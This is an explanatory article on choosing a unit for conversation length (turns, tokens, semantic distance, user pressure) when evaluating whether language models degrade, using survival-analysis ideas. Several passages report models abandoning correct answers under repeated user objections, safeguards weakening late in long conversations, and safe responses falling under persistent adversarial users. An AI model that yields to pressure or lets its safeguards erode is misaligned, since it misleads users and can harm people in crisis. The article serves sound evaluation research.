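# Turns, Tokens, Semantic Distance or User Pressure: How to Measure the Length of a Conversation When Testing Whether a Language Model Degrades

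## What it means to measure the length of a conversation

Researchers can measure the length of a conversation with a language model in several ways, and their choice affects the result when they test whether the model gets worse as the conversation goes on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer less accurately late in a conversation, lose track of instructions, or help with something they would have refused at the start. "Late" might mean after many exchanges, after a lot of text, after the topic has moved far from where it began, or after the user has argued for a while.

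Many studies count in turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so a user who asks for a soup recipe and then for a version without cream has had two turns. Some researchers count each message separately, which would make the same conversation four turns long, so a reader has to convert their figures before comparing them. The other common unit is the token, the piece of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. A model might handle "soup" as one token and "creaminess" as two.

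### Where a change within a conversation comes from

As a conversation continues, the context grows. The context is the text the model can see when it writes its next reply. At the second turn of the soup conversation, it holds the first request, the first recipe and the request to leave out the cream. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it writes, stay the same from the first reply to the last, so nothing in the model wears out as a person's energy or patience might after three hours of talk.

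The model carries nothing else over from one reply to the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" in its documentation for developers: either the developer's software or OpenAI's own servers must supply the earlier messages again every time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page from the company that makes Claude, likens the context to a "working memory", which in recent Claude models holds up to a million tokens. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, writes the context at turn t as

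C(t) = (u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, r₍t−1₎, u₍t₎)

where each u is a user message and each r a reply. The replies matter here. A mistake that the model makes at turn 2 is part of its input at turn 3 and at every turn after that.

Şenol also measured how much a model's own replies can affect its accuracy. The experiment split 48 arithmetic word problems into pieces, revealed one piece per turn, and compared giving the model the full conversation so far with giving it only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69 percent of the problems with its replies in the context and 90 percent without them. Mistral-7B solved 6 percent with them and 35 percent without. Llama-4 Scout solved 85 and 96 percent, though with 48 problems a gap of that size could be chance. The weights, the user's messages and the number of turns were the same in both conditions, so the loss came from the text in the context. But removing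 the replies also shortens the context and shifts the position of the messages in it, so Şenol does not attribute the whole effect to what the replies contained.

Chance is the other reason two replies may differ. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same context can produce a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. A single bad answer at turn 15 is therefore weak evidence of decline, and researchers need many runs at both turn 1 and turn 15.

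This simple picture holds when an experiment sends a full transcript to one fixed model, but consumer products can depart from it. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Fable 5 (2026), the standing instructions that the company puts before the user's first message, mentions that a person can switch models mid-conversation. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would route some sensitive conversations to a different model, whatever the user had picked. The weights can then change between replies. The model may also receive only part of the original transcript. Anthropic offers developers a feature that replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, and its chat interface may drop the oldest text first. A test of the ChatGPT or Claude app therefore measures the model together with any model switching and context changes. To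 avoid this, Şenol switched off memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting on the server, so that the stored records would contain exactly what the model had received.

### Degradation, dose and time to failure

Behavioral degradation is a fall in a named measure, such as accuracy, safe responses or keeping to instructions, since the start of the conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 at the third turn, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-4o degraded less but still scored lower at the third turn, which is why degradation and quality should be measured separately.

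Evaluators need to state which measure they used because different measures can move in opposite directions. Şenol ran a second experiment with dialogues of 100 turns, in which the model had to keep track of quantities such as a budget or a warehouse's stock. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated attempts at the same reply grew more alike. An evaluator who had measured only that similarity would have reported an improvement.

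A clock is the quantity on the horizontal axis when someone plots a model's behavior against the length of an interaction. For example, a chart with turns as its clock might show refusal rates at turns 1, 5 and 10, and the same refusals could be plotted at 500, 4,000 and 9,000 tokens instead. The plotted line is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, where the dose might be milligrams of a drug and the response a drop in blood pressure. Here the dose is the clock and the response is the model's behavior. In Şenol's 100-turn dialogues, which use turns as the dose, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns. Şenol held the difficulty of the questions fixed so that harder questions later in the dialogue could not explain the drop.

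Calling the length of a conversation a "dose" assumes that its units are standard. A pharmacologist sets a dose in milligrams, which are the same in every laboratory, but twenty turns in one laboratory may have very little in common with twenty turns in another.

Averages per turn suit behavior that comes and goes. For failures that matter the first time they happen, such as giving dangerous instructions, researchers instead measure how long a conversation lasts before the first one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) did this in *Time-To-Inconsistency* with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They started with questions the model had answered correctly, followed up with as many as eight challenges, such as a misleading hint or an appeal to expert opinion, and recorded the first wrong answer.

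Two quantities describe data of this kind. The hazard, h(t), is the probability of a first failure at step t, given no failure so far: for instance, the chance that a model gives way at the third challenge after it has withstood two. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of conversations that have not yet failed at each clock value. If 81 of 100 conversations are still free of failure after the second challenge, S(2) is 0.81. To survive to step t, a conversation has to get through every step up to t, which gives

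S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Long conversations fail more often than short ones even when the model does not degrade, because they contain more chances to fail. Suppose the hazard, the chance of failing at a given turn after no earlier failure, is 0.05 at every turn. The model is then no worse at turn 20 than at turn 1, yet only about 36 conversations in 100 get through twenty turns without a failure, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. A report that "most long conversations eventually went wrong" is therefore compatible with no degradation, and only a rising hazard would be evidence of it.

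Many conversations also end before any failure is seen. These conversations are called censored, and their failure points are unknown. In Li and colleagues' data, a model that still gave the right answer after the eighth challenge might have abandoned it at the ninth or never. Most of a dataset can be censored. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, choose at each of 20 steps between taking one point immediately, which ended the run, and waiting for two points at the end. They counted taking the one point as failure, and more than four in five runs reached step 20 without failing. Discarding those runs would leave only failures and make the models look far more impatient than they were. Survival methods avoid this by treating a censored run as evidence only about the steps it lasted.

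### "Long" without a unit

On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, OpenAI wrote, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

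This was an important admission, because OpenAI can see both the model and how people use it. But the claim can't be tested as it stands, since OpenAI named no unit of length and no threshold. The wording suggests at least two units, turns ("back-and-forth") and elapsed time ("many messages over a long period of time"). Elapsed time is an odd measure for a model with fixed weights, because an hour's silence between two messages adds nothing to the context unless the user or the product records it there. Time may well matter for the person, and OpenAI mentions that ChatGPT suggests a break during "very long sessions", but it doesn't say how long those are.

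OpenAI's later announcements also do not specify how long a "long" conversation is. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that the company's then-latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" on a set of difficult cases about self-harm and suicide. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in "long single-conversation scenarios" had improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases where the danger was to others. An outside team trying to check these figures would not know whether to test conversations of fifteen turns or two hundred.

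According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall worsen as the token count grows, an effect the company calls "context rot". Anthropic can also append a note, the "long_conversation_reminder", to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions, but the published prompt does not give the conversation length at which the note appears.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) quoted OpenAI's wording in *Is Length Really A Liability?* and tested it by putting the same yes-or-no questions to three small models, either at the start of a conversation or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers rose relative to incorrect ones as the conversation grew longer if the earlier turns were empty procedural confirmations. Over the same numbers of turns, they fell if the earlier turns had nudged the model toward the wrong answer. These models are far smaller than the ones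 in ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about how OpenAI's safeguards behave, but it shows that length alone does not determine the direction of the change, let alone its size.

### Four clocks and three conversations

There are four main ways to measure the length of a conversation: turns, tokens, semantic distance and user pressure. Turns and tokens are counts. Semantic distance is how far the conversation has moved in meaning. To compute it, a program converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures the distances between the lists. Semantic distance can be measured as semantic displacement, which is the distance from the first message to the latest, or as semantic path length, which is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages. User pressure covers what the user does to move the model from its position,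 such as objecting, insisting or appealing to authority.

The table compares three invented conversations of 20 turns each. In the first, a user pastes in 20 unrelated emails, one at a time, for proofreading. In the second, a user asks about a single fact and then disputes the answer 19 times. The third is a friendly chat that moves from gardening to films to a cousin's wedding. The figures assume 1,200 tokens per turn for the emails, 100 for the dispute and 300 for the chat. They also assume average semantic distances between consecutive user messages of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, where 0 means the messages have the same meaning.

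| Conversation | Turns | Tokens | Semantic path length | User pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading 20 unrelated emails | 20 | 24,000 | 11.4 | none |
| Disputing one fact | 20 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 19 objections |
| Wandering friendly chat | 20 | 6,000 | 9.5 | none |

By turns, the three conversations are equally long. By tokens, the proofreading is twelve times as long as the dispute, which contains less text than two of the emails. By semantic distance, the proofreading and the chat are close in length, and the dispute barely moves from its starting point. By user pressure, only the dispute has any length. The other two stay at zero throughout, so if the model starts missing typos at the eighteenth email, a chart with pressure on its horizontal axis can't show when the change happened.

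Within any one of these conversations, the measures of length are much harder to tell apart. Each turn of the dispute adds about 100 tokens and, after the opening question, one objection. If the model gives in at turn 15, it does so at about 1,500 tokens and at the fourteenth objection. Repeating the same dispute, however many times, would not show which of the three numbers mattered.

Some researchers who plot behavior by turns have questioned this unit. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns rose. The paper calls turns "a weak measure" of how much history a model has to handle, since a turn can be any length, and prefers the total duration of the user's audio. The conversations were short by the standards of current models, and the earlier replies had been cleared of errors, so the stable scores may not carry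 over to ordinary use. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safe responses became rarer as users kept pursuing a harmful goal. The paper attributes the decline to the users' persistence, which is closer to user pressure than to a count of turns.

Which clock gives curves that other people can reproduce with their own conversations, and what goes wrong when an evaluation uses a different one? Reproducibility is only one of the formal criteria for a good clock, but other people can do little with a curve they can't reproduce. In the dispute, for example, a company might read the failure at turn 15 as a failure at 1,500 tokens and cap its conversations there. The cap would cut off the proofreader in the middle of the second email but still let the user with the disputed fact make 14 objections.

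## What makes one clock better than another

Engineers have long had to choose between competing clocks. A car has both an age and a mileage, and a warranty usually limits both. For aircraft, Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, list calendar age, flight hours and number of landings. Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, looked for a single time scale that would explain a pattern of failures simply. Their example was the onset of breast cancer, for which they combined a woman's age with the time since the birth of her first child. The theory that followed concerns the time to a first failure, so it applies to conversations if the failure is, say, the first unsafe reply and the measures of use are turns, tokens or objections.

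### The ideal clock

A good clock should give the same reading to conversations that are equally close to failing. Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, makes this exact by defining an "ideal time scale". For conversations, the definition is

Pr(no failure by step t | H) = G(c(t, H))

H is the history of the conversation, including how long each message was and when the user objected. The clock's value at step t is c(t, H), and G is the survival curve plotted against the clock. G has to be the same for every history, so the chance that a conversation has reached step t without a failure depends on its history only through the clock's value.

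If tokens are the ideal clock for some model, the same share of conversations should still be free of failure after twenty turns of 100 tokens as after five turns of 400, because both come to 2,000 tokens. If the shares differ, the token count leaves out something that affects failure. Duchesne proves that failure times measured on an ideal clock are statistically independent of the histories, and evaluators can test for this independence. In this example, knowing whether a conversation's messages were long or short should not help predict the token count at which it fails.

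The definition of an ideal clock doesn't fix its units. If token count is ideal, so are token count in thousands and the square root of token count, because conversations that are equally old by one of these measures are equally old by the others.

Survival analysis requires a clock that never runs backward, because the share of conversations that have not yet failed can't rise again. This rules out semantic displacement, which rises and then falls when a user moves from soup to a cousin's wedding and back to soup. Semantic path length only grows, so it qualifies. The number of tokens in the context can also drop, when software replaces old messages with a summary, but the total number of tokens exchanged can't. The restriction matters less for behavior that comes and goes, such as accuracy. An evaluator can reasonably plot the accuracy score against a quantity that sometimes falls, and check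 whether conversations at the same value have the same average score however they got there.

### Exchange rates between clocks

Most proposed clocks use only running totals. A model of failure is "collapsible" if the chance of survival depends on the history only through the current totals, for instance the n turns and k tokens so far:

Pr(no failure by turn n | H) = G(φ(n, k))

The order in which the turns and tokens arrived then makes no difference. David Oakes introduced this condition in 1995 and reviewed it in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility* (2026).

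The simplest collapsible clock is a weighted sum, such as

c = turns + η × tokens

where the constant η sets an exchange rate. If η is 0.001, then 1,000 tokens age a conversation as much as one turn does. On that clock, the 20 proofread emails in the table above come to 44 units, the friendly chat to 26 and the dispute over one fact to 22. Duchesne illustrates the idea with smoking. If each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day, a person of 50 who has smoked 3,650 packs is as old as a non-smoker of 60. Such rates are easy to communicate and easy to over-read: Oakes discusses how hard it is to turn them into statements about what would have happened to one individual.

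A weighted sum of measures can work perfectly even when each measure works badly alone. Gertsbakh gives a hypothetical case in *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, a memoir of the Soviet aviation engineer who was his teacher and co-author. A quarter of a set of devices fail after 1,000 hours and 5,000 cycles of operation, half after 3,000 hours and 3,000 cycles, and a quarter after 5,000 hours and 1,000 cycles. An operator who must prevent every failure and tracks only hours has to replace every device just before 1,000 hours. But hours plus cycles equals 6,000 at every failure, and replacing devices just before they reach that total cuts the cost per hour by about half.

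Totals aren't always enough, though. Two ten-turn conversations might each have nine turns of 100 tokens and one of 5,000, in which the user pastes in a long document. In one conversation the document comes at turn 1, and in the other at turn 10. Both end at ten turns and 5,900 tokens, so any clock built from those totals gives them the same age. Whether that is right depends on how the failure happens.

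Duchesne and Rosenthal (2003), in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models*, separate two mechanisms. In the first, an item fails when its accumulated wear crosses a threshold. A language model that breaks down once its context passes some number of tokens would fit this mechanism, and total tokens would be the right measure. In the second, wear raises the chance of a fatal accident at every moment. For a language model, the hazard at each turn would rise with the length of the context. The early document would then add to the risk at all ten turns, and the late one only at the last. The context lengths over the ten turns sum to 54,500 tokens with the early document and 10,400 with the late one, about five times the exposure for the same final total. Duchesne and Rosenthal prove that when the hazard rises in proportion to accumulated wear, a collapsible clock exists only under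 assumptions they call "somewhat unnatural". An evaluator who thinks this mechanism applies should use the running sum of context lengths as the clock, not the latest length.

Both mechanisms assume that the damage is permanent. Duchesne and Rosenthal point out that a collapsible model needs this assumption, since later events can never lower the clock's value. The assumption fails when the user corrects an early mistake and the model is then as reliable as before.

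Researchers can also use two clocks at once. In *Competing risks models with two time scales*, Carollo, Putter and colleagues (2025) let the hazard vary smoothly over both, as when the risk of death after a cancer diagnosis depends on age and time since the diagnosis. A conversation test could similarly estimate a hazard for every combination of turns and tokens. This would require many conversations, some with short messages and some with long ones, and most people would still want to read the result along one axis.

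### The coefficient of variation

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh define the best clock as the one on which failure times have the smallest coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They applied this definition to engineering problems in *Multiple Time Scales and the Lifetime Coefficient of Variation* (1997). Dividing by the mean removes the units, so a spread in turns can be compared with a spread in tokens. In Gertsbakh's example, the coefficient is 0.47 on hours, 0.47 on cycles and zero on their sum.

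Here are six invented conversations, three with short turns and three with long ones.

| Conversation | Tokens per turn | Turn of first failure | Tokens at first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 18 | 1,800 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| C | 100 | 22 | 2,200 |
| D | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| E | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| F | 400 | 6 | 2,400 |

Measured in turns, the failures have a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 7.4, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.59. Measured in tokens, the mean is 2,067 and the standard deviation is 189, which gives 0.09. Tokens align these failures far better because the short-turn and long-turn conversations fail after very different numbers of turns (20 and 5.3 on average) but similar numbers of tokens (2,000 and 2,133).

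Combining turns and tokens into one clock lowers the coefficient only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.085. This uses Duchesne's formula for the constant η that minimizes the coefficient. For these six conversations, η is 0.108, which makes one turn count as about nine tokens. The improvement is not evidence that turns matter in their own right, because a clock with an adjustable constant can always fit the data used to adjust it at least as well as turns or tokens alone.

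A clock can get a smaller coefficient on this test without aligning the failures any better. Suppose that all six conversations began with the same 10,000-token system prompt and the evaluator included it in the count. The mean would rise, the spread would stay the same, and the coefficient on tokens would drop from 0.09 to 0.016. Numbering the turns from 101 instead of 1 would lower the coefficient on turns to 0.07, below the original 0.09 for tokens. Neither change affects the order of the failures, so neither can turn a bad clock into an ideal one. Duchesne accordingly finds "no obvious connection" in general between a small coefficient and an ideal time scale.

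Duchesne proves that if each conversation adds tokens at its own steady rate, and some clock of the form "turns plus a constant times tokens" is ideal, then minimizing the coefficient will find that clock, given enough data. The invented data fall within this narrower setting, but six conversations are not enough. Part of the spread on tokens is also rounding, because the conversations with 400 tokens per turn can register a failure only at multiples of 400. Every conversation in the table failed, but a censored one would have no failure point to enter, and Duchesne developed rank-based methods partly to deal with such cases.

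### Why a good fit after the fact proves little

An ideal clock always exists, and this is less helpful than it sounds. Duchesne's proof uses the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk that a conversation has run so far. With a hazard of h(s) at each turn s, it is

Λ(t) = −[ln(1 − h(1)) + ln(1 − h(2)) + … + ln(1 − h(t))]

When the hazards are small, this is close to their plain sum. The chance of surviving to turn t is e^(−Λ(t)) whatever the history, so Λ meets the definition of an ideal clock. But it does so only because the failure probabilities are built into it, so evaluators would need to know exactly how the model fails before they could compute Λ.

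*The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis* (Brown, Barbieri and colleagues, 2001) explains a more general form of this fact to neuroscientists who study when nerve cells fire. For any process that produces events at random times, measuring time by the process's own cumulative hazard turns the events into a Poisson process with a rate of one. The gaps between events still vary, like those between the clicks of a Geiger counter, but they are independent of one another, and the risk of an event stays constant.

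Rescaling the clock can hide the degradation that an evaluation was meant to find. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of failing at each of the first ten turns and a 20 percent chance at every later turn. If the clock advances by one unit for each early turn and by 22 for each later one, the hazard is about 1 percent per unit throughout. The model then looks steady on a chart, even though its chance of failing at each turn rose twentyfold.

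Brown and colleagues use the theorem in reverse, to test a proposed hazard. If the hazard is right, the rescaled events should look like a unit-rate Poisson process. They tried this on 486 spikes from a nerve cell in a monkey. Two models fell outside the 95 percent bounds over part of the range. Both made the firing rate depend only on the time since a cue. A model that also used the time since the previous spike stayed inside the bounds. The check can therefore reject a bad model even on the data used to fit it.

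It is much weaker when each conversation supplies a single first failure and the evaluator pools all of them. Suppose someone estimates the hazard at each turn from the six conversations in the table, ignoring how long the turns were. The rescaled failures will fit the expected pattern about as well as six points can. They would fit equally well if the clock were tokens or minutes, because the hazard would still be estimated from the same failures. The evaluator can distinguish the clocks by comparing where the two groups fail on each. All three long-turn conversations fail before any of the short-turn ones when length is measured in turns, but the two groups are mixed together when it is measured in tokens, as they should be if the token count has captured what matters about the history.

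So an evaluator should settle on a clock before testing it on conversations unlike those that suggested it. In the invented example, an evaluator who favors tokens could run new conversations at 50 tokens per turn and predict that failures will center on turn 41, since 2,067 divided by 50 is about 41. One who favors turns would still predict failures around turn 13. Failures near turn 25 would be evidence against both clocks.

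Good predictions under the old conditions can't replace this. Duchesne simulated 100 failures in items that age by both time and use, with a true exchange rate η of 840. The fitted value was about 30 million, yet the fitted model's survival probabilities were close to the true ones (0.87 instead of 0.89, for example, and 0.26 instead of 0.27). Use dominated the clock at either value of η, so the data could hardly show how much time contributed. The error would matter only for items that saw almost no use, and the simulation contained few of those. Duchesne concludes that precise estimates of a clock require large differences between histories and failures that occur at nearly the same reading on the right clock. A test set in which every conversation runs at about 300 tokens per turn lacks those differences, however many conversations it contains.

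### Predicting failure, causing it and setting the dose

A clock can predict failures without causing them. For example, conversations that last longer usually contain more text, so minutes since the first message might predict failure almost as well as tokens do, even though a pause adds nothing to the context. An evaluator could insert an hour's pause before a message and check whether the failure rate changes.

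A company can use any measure that rises before failures to decide which conversations a person should review. To prevent failures, for instance by capping the length of conversations, it needs to measure something that contributes to them.

To find out whether a clock causes failures, an evaluator has to be able to set it, but evaluators can only partly control some clocks. Statisticians distinguish external measures, which develop independently of the failure, from internal ones, which reflect the condition of the item. Duchesne classes a car's mileage as external and the wear on a part as internal. His definition of an ideal time scale covers only external measures, and in 1999 he left extending it to internal ones for further research. Duchesne and Rosenthal similarly assume that use develops independently of wear.

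The number of turns in a conversation is external if the evaluator sets it beforehand, but the token count isn't, because the model writes part of the text. For example, a model might write 300-token replies while it is on track, then begin to repeat itself and write 1,500-token replies in the two turns before it fails. The token count would then jump shortly before every failure. On a chart, this would look like an effect of length, even though the extra length is a symptom of trouble that has already started.

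Verbosity also distorts comparisons between models when length is measured in tokens. Suppose two models receive the same script of 50-token messages and both first fail at turn 20. One writes 150-token replies and the other writes 450-token replies. The first model fails at 4,000 tokens and the second at 10,000, so the wordier model appears to last two and a half times as long.

Counting only the user's tokens removes this problem, since both models then fail at 1,000. But it leaves out text that may be causing the degradation, such as the model's own replies in Şenol's arithmetic experiment. The evaluator can also write the model's earlier replies in advance, at a chosen length, and measure only what comes next. This lets the evaluator set the whole token count, but the model is then continuing from replies it did not write.

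User pressure raises the same difficulty when the simulated user is adaptive, meaning that its next message depends on the model's last reply. Suppose that such a user objects until the model gives in, up to eight times, and that each objection has a 10 percent chance of success. Of 100 conversations, about 48 reach the eighth objection, and the model gives in at that point in about 5 of them. If an evaluator plots failures against the total number of objections, every conversation with seven or fewer will have failed, compared with one in ten of those with eight. Pressure would therefore seem to protect the model, when in fact the conversations with few objections ended early because the model had given in. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the hazard, which is the share of conversations still running at each objection that fail there. This gives the correct figure of 10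 percent for every objection.

The hazard calculation doesn't help if the user also adjusts how hard to push. A simulated user that becomes more forceful whenever the model wavers will send its strongest objections mostly to models that were about to give way anyway, so forceful objections will look more effective than they are. The evaluator can prevent this with a fixed script that sends the same objections in the same order whatever the model replies. This makes the conversation somewhat less realistic, since a scripted user may keep disputing a claim that the model has already withdrawn.

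## Counting turns

An evaluator can count turns with only a transcript and a rule for where one turn ends and the next begins. These rules vary, so the same piece of work can count as one turn or four.

### Messages, turns and passes

In an ordinary chat the user and the model alternate, so message m belongs to turn m/2, rounded up. For example, the model's tenth reply is message 20. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* counts individual messages, and its 101 messages are about 50 turns.

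Researchers also differ on whether to count the question they score. Neergaard and colleagues include it, so their length of 21 means 20 earlier turns plus the test question, and a question with nothing before it has length 1. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, count only the earlier conversation, in units they call rounds, so the same two questions would come after round 20 and at round 0.

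Agents make turns much harder to count. An agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly while it uses tools, such as running commands or editing files, until it has an answer for the user. Anthropic's agent documentation defines a turn as one pass through this loop, in which the model writes something and the software runs any tools the model requested and returns the results. In the documentation's example, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file, and Claude takes four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot agent, also treats each call to the model as a turn. OpenAI's *Running agents* treats everything up to the final answer as a single turn. Under OpenAI's rules, a message the user sends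 while the agent is still working steers the current turn instead of starting a new one.

Here the whole test-fixing job counts as one turn of four passes. The number of passes per turn varies. Anthropic estimates two or three passes for a question about which files are in a folder, while a large code change can take dozens of tool calls. An evaluator needs the log to convert between turns and passes, and has to read it carefully because Anthropic's software labels tool results as user messages. A script that counts user messages would find several in the test-fixing job, although the person sent only one.

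The choice of unit changes the hazard as well as the length. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of a first error on each pass, its chance of an error in a turn of four passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. Two laboratories could correctly report 5 percent and 18.5 percent "per turn" for the same agent if one counted each pass as a turn and the other counted all four passes as one turn.

### A new chance to fail at every reply

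Turns would be the right measure if failures depended on how many replies the model writes, regardless of the length of the text. Each turn gives the model another chance to fail and adds another of its own replies to the context.

The first of these is enough to make failures pile up, even if the model never degrades. With the same hazard h at every turn, the survival curve is simply

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

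At the 5 percent hazard in the earlier example, 60 percent of conversations survive 10 turns, 36 percent survive 20, and 8 percent survive 50.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a task can be before the share of error-free runs drops to some level s. In terms of the hazard, their "horizon length" is

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − h)

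For s = 0.5 and a hazard of 5 percent, H is 13.5, so fewer than half the conversations get through the fourteenth turn. Halving the hazard to 2.5 percent raises H to 27.4. A company could therefore double the length of conversation that its model usually survives without changing how late replies compare with early ones.

When a model degrades, its hazard rises over the conversation. Suppose a second model has a hazard of 0.47 percent at turn 1, and the hazard grows by 0.47 percentage points with every turn, to 9.4 percent at turn 20. About 36 percent of its conversations survive 20 turns, the same as for the model with the constant hazard. An evaluator who ran only 20-turn conversations and reported how many went wrong could not tell the two models apart. After 10 turns, however, 77 percent of the second model's conversations survive, compared with 60 percent of the first's. Plotting the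 hazard at each turn shows that only the second model is getting worse. For a measure that doesn't stop at the first failure, such as accuracy, degradation appears as a score that falls from turn to turn.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The second part of the mechanism, the model's own replies in the context, could make the hazard rise. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is trivial at any single turn. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user gives a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies to "alarm" and then "coach" are 88 and 57. The user supplies all the knowledge and planning the task requires.

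They scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which makes it a survival curve. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake does not count against every later reply.

The first experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. This is weak evidence of degradation, because a constant chance of about 5 percent of failing at each turn would produce nearly the same result. Turn accuracy also fell, which is stronger evidence.

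Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the fraction that were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting value, which suggests that the longer context lowered it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. The turn number was the same in every condition and the text was about equally long, so the errors must have caused the further drop.

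Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and that after a long run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Larger models were no less susceptible. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors in that history rose.

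The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning.

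Later work makes it doubtful that reasoning is a general cure. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 proprietary and open-weight models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The reasoning models may have been able to ignore wrong totals in the dictionary task because a total is only a number, whereas a failed attempt contains a line of argument that a model can copy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance declined as the number of wrong answers in the context grew, even when the researchers drew those answers at random. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests conversations that have to stay within a given period of time. Models answered the last question less accurately when they relied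 on their own earlier answers than when the researchers supplied a correct context. With the correct context, extra turns helped up to a moderate length.

A single altered reply can cause lasting damage. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger for 400 turns, numbering each record. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 turns. In a follow-up, Serval edited one reply, at turn 100 or soon after, so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put the right number in front of every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two turns.

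The scoring rule also matters in this case. Every reply after the edit is wrong under Serval's rule, which compares each number with the true count, so a chart of accuracy would drop to zero and stay there. The same replies are right under Sinha and colleagues' rule for turn accuracy, because each adds one to the number before it. An evaluator who plotted only the first score could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to count, when a single error had carried through the later replies.

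In self-conditioning, errors in the context raise the risk of further errors. The number of turns matters only indirectly, as a rough measure of how many errors the model has had the opportunity to make. Two conversations at turn 100 can have very different prospects if only one has a clean history, so the number of turns fails the main test of an ideal clock. Sinha and colleagues also improved Gemma3 12B's accuracy without changing the number of turns, by showing it only the most recent turns of its history. Its accuracy rose as they showed it fewer. This remedy suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure, but it wouldn't work if the user refers back to an instruction from an hour ago.

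The dictionary task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of agents. They estimated that about 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They made these judgments after the fact, without a control condition, and they warn that it is hard to say which steps of such a task are correct.

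### The same work in more turns

If turns matter in themselves, splitting the same work over more turns should make a model less accurate. Sinha and colleagues test this in an appendix to their paper by fixing the total number of look-ups and additions and varying how many the model does per turn. For example, the model could receive a hundred words one at a time over a hundred turns, or ten at a time over ten turns.

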